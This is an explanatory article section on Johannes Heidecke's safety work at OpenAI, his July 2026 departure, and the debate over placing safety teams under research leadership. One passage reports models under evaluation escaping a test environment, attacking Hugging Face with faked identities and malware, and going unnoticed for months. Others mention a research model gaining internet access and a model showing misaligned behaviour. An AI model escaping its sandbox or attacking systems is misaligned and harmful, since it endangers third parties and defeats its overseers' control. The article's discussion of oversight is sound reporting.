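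OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer answers overall that fell short of what the company wanted. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39–52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Heise online questioned why OpenAI had used the older GPT-4o for one comparison and the previous version of GPT-5 for another. Improvements look larger against a weaker model, so the comparison with the previous GPT-5 better shows the effect of the October update.

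The percentages in the table measure how often ChatGPT followed rules that OpenAI had written. The clinicians' involvement makes it more likely that the rules were good, but the scores do not measure whether anyone went on to get help. OpenAI reported that the new model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but in a later update it still described recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge". The signs can be slight and scattered across many messages.

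Heidecke had worked on a much simpler version of the problem in 2024, in the research on soft refusals. In 2025 the model policy team, led by his co-author Andrea Vallone, was responsible for the research on how ChatGPT should answer people in crisis. Heidecke's part in the October update is unclear.

He became more directly responsible for this work soon afterwards. In October 2025, at a time of growing scrutiny of ChatGPT, Vallone told colleagues that she was leaving at the end of the year, WIRED reported in *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. Kayla Wood, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company was looking for a replacement and that Vallone's team would report directly to Heidecke in the meantime. The word "directly" suggests that Vallone may already have reported to him, but WIRED did not say so. It is unclear whether OpenAI found a permanent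 replacement before Heidecke left.

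## Leaving OpenAI in July 2026

Heidecke told colleagues in the second week of July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. Zeff reported the news in WIRED on 10 July, along with a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

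Zeff did not quote what Heidecke told staff. Engadget attributed a memo to him, but the only memo in the WIRED article is Chen's, so Engadget probably mixed up the two men. Chen also gave WIRED a short statement thanking Heidecke for his contributions. Heidecke does not seem to have made any public statement about leaving.

His last day is uncertain too. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, wrote that he was leaving at the end of July, but gave no source. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, gave a date of 24 July, but this was probably someone else's last day. Chang's article came out on 9 July, the day before Zeff's, and described a senior safety and policy executive. That description fits Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who had told colleagues earlier in the week that he was leaving after nine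 years. By 14 August, Axios was describing Heidecke as having already left.

It is also unclear why Heidecke left. Zeff wrote that his departure followed the reorganisation. The reorganisation may have caused it, or Heidecke may already have decided to leave and OpenAI may have drawn up the new structure knowing that he would go. Gizmodo found no direct evidence for the suspicion that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Its more generous explanation was that the industry is still immature, so the points at which a company needs safety checks may keep moving.

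### Should safety report to research?

Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and to have a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

To see why speed matters, take an invented example in which testing a model and fixing the problems found takes three weeks. A company that releases a model every six months can leave this work until the end and lose little time. If it releases one every six weeks, the same work takes half the cycle, so it has to do less testing, release models less often or, as Chen planned, start earlier.

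Heidecke's research gives this argument some support. Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment both change how a model learns, so researchers can't add them in the last week before a launch. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched the week he announced his departure, also gives the argument some support. According to Zeff, OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. A filter on the finished product can block some bad answers, but it doesn't change the tendencies the model learned in training.

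An even better example is an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models did serious damage before any release. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that models under evaluation broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. They faked identities and planted malware, and nobody caught them for months. A safety check just before launch would have come too late. But the people running the experiments had missed the problem, which is a reason to have someone outside their team watching.

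The Next Web reported that critics, whom it did not name, thought a safety team under research had less power to delay or block a launch. One identifiable critic, aidatumpoint, objected that the safety teams now answered to Glaese, who answered to Chen. If Jain wanted two more weeks of testing and the people training the model wanted to release it, Glaese or Chen could settle the dispute, and the chief executive might never hear about it. Both Glaese and Chen were also responsible for research.

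A critic can also accept everything Chen said about speed and reach the opposite conclusion. Shorter release cycles put more pressure on anyone who asks for more time, so that person might have a greater need for a manager with no stake in the schedule.

The best evidence that safety work can lose out inside OpenAI comes from Superalignment, a team the company set up in 2023 to prevent AI from disempowering or even wiping out humanity. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, but it got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power (Daily Maverick, 2024). He similarly told the Financial Times in August 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour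 of "shiny products".

However, having its own name, leaders and a public promise did not protect Superalignment. Its history is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's safety promises, but it is weaker evidence that a separate team would have done better in 2026.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, gave the critics more recent evidence. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that going from launch to launch left too little room for care, and he called for the kind of rigour found at nuclear plants. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach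 he thought was becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson was well placed to see the effects of the pace Chen had described. But he blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and a new reporting line may do little to make that culture better or worse.

It is hard to tell how much independence Safety Systems lost, because it is unclear whom Heidecke reported to before. The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so he may have had little independence to begin with. He also had no formal veto over releases, so the reorganisation could have reduced only informal influence, such as the ability to take a disagreement directly to OpenAI's top leadership.

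Chen had a strong case for bringing safety staff in earlier but a weaker one for putting them under research, because people can work alongside a training team every day and still report to someone outside it. In the parts of his memo that Zeff quoted, Chen does not explain why the reporting line also had to change.

### Other departures since 2024

Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The table lists leaders of safety work and related areas who left OpenAI between May 2024 and August 2026. Some had changed jobs within the company before leaving.

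| Date | Who left | Area | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Safety Systems | Heidecke took over in 2024 |
| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone | Model policy | The team reported to Heidecke while OpenAI looked for a replacement |
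| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment, until February 2026 | OpenAI had already disbanded the team |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | Safety Advisory Group | Her successor is unclear |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Safety Systems | Jain became interim head |
| By mid-August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | Ethics | Her successor is unclear |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Brundage's team studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for it. Mission Alignment was a small team that promoted OpenAI's stated aim of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that seven employees moved to other teams when OpenAI broke up the team.

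Nine people in a little over two years is high turnover, and three of the teams they had led no longer existed. Each change also makes it harder for staff and outsiders to know who is responsible for a promise the company made a year earlier.

The departures had different causes. Sutskever had clashed with Altman over how fast to develop AI, and Leike had fought for resources. Brundage had run into limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). Weng left to help found the company Thinking Machines Lab. There is no stated reason for Heidecke's departure, so it would be a mistake to assume that he shared Leike's complaints.

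OpenAI also lost many safety staff below the leadership level in 2024. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the departures had not been coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". His comment is good evidence of discouragement in 2024, but he made it almost two years before Heidecke left.

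It is also hard to know whether safety leaders were leaving faster than other executives. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, including people from sales and operations with no safety role. The table also omits arrivals, such as Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026 to run preparedness. The number of departures depends on who counts as a safety leader, and the newsletter aidatumpoint put Heidecke fifth or sixth.

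### After Heidecke

Heidecke does not seem to have announced a new job by early December 2026. It is unclear whether Jain became his permanent successor. In July, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for one. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". That may mean OpenAI had made her appointment permanent, or it may just have been shorthand. OpenAI does not seem to have announced anyone else.

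The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had also described senior staff taking responsibility for separate subjects, so the accounts differ mainly on whether there was still a team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

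This could make Jain's job broader than Heidecke's, though it is unclear how much of the preparedness work Heidecke had overseen. It also divides the work by subject, so biology specialists can work directly with the people building a model, but someone still has to notice dangers that no single subject covers. The alignment teams were changing too, in what Axios, citing WIRED, called a "messy reorganization". According to the Financial Times, the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

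Soon after the reorganization, in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it improved its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It was also rewriting its safety rules and tightening the limits on what models could access during research.

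Putting safety under research did not stop OpenAI from halting work on a model, but this case was unusually clear. The models had already attacked another company, and the framework called for a halt at Critical anyway. OpenAI did not say who made the decision in early August, so it is unclear whether the safety teams had to push for the halt. A disagreement over a model that had not caused a public scandal would be a better test of the critics' argument.

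The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the revised practice. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews put checks much earlier than the launch, as Chen had wanted. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. These changes are to procedure, and it is unclear whether OpenAI also changed who reported to whom that autumn.

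Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would send assessors to work inside the company and evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors do not work for Glaese or Chen, which partly addresses the objection about independence. It is less clear whether they could delay a release.
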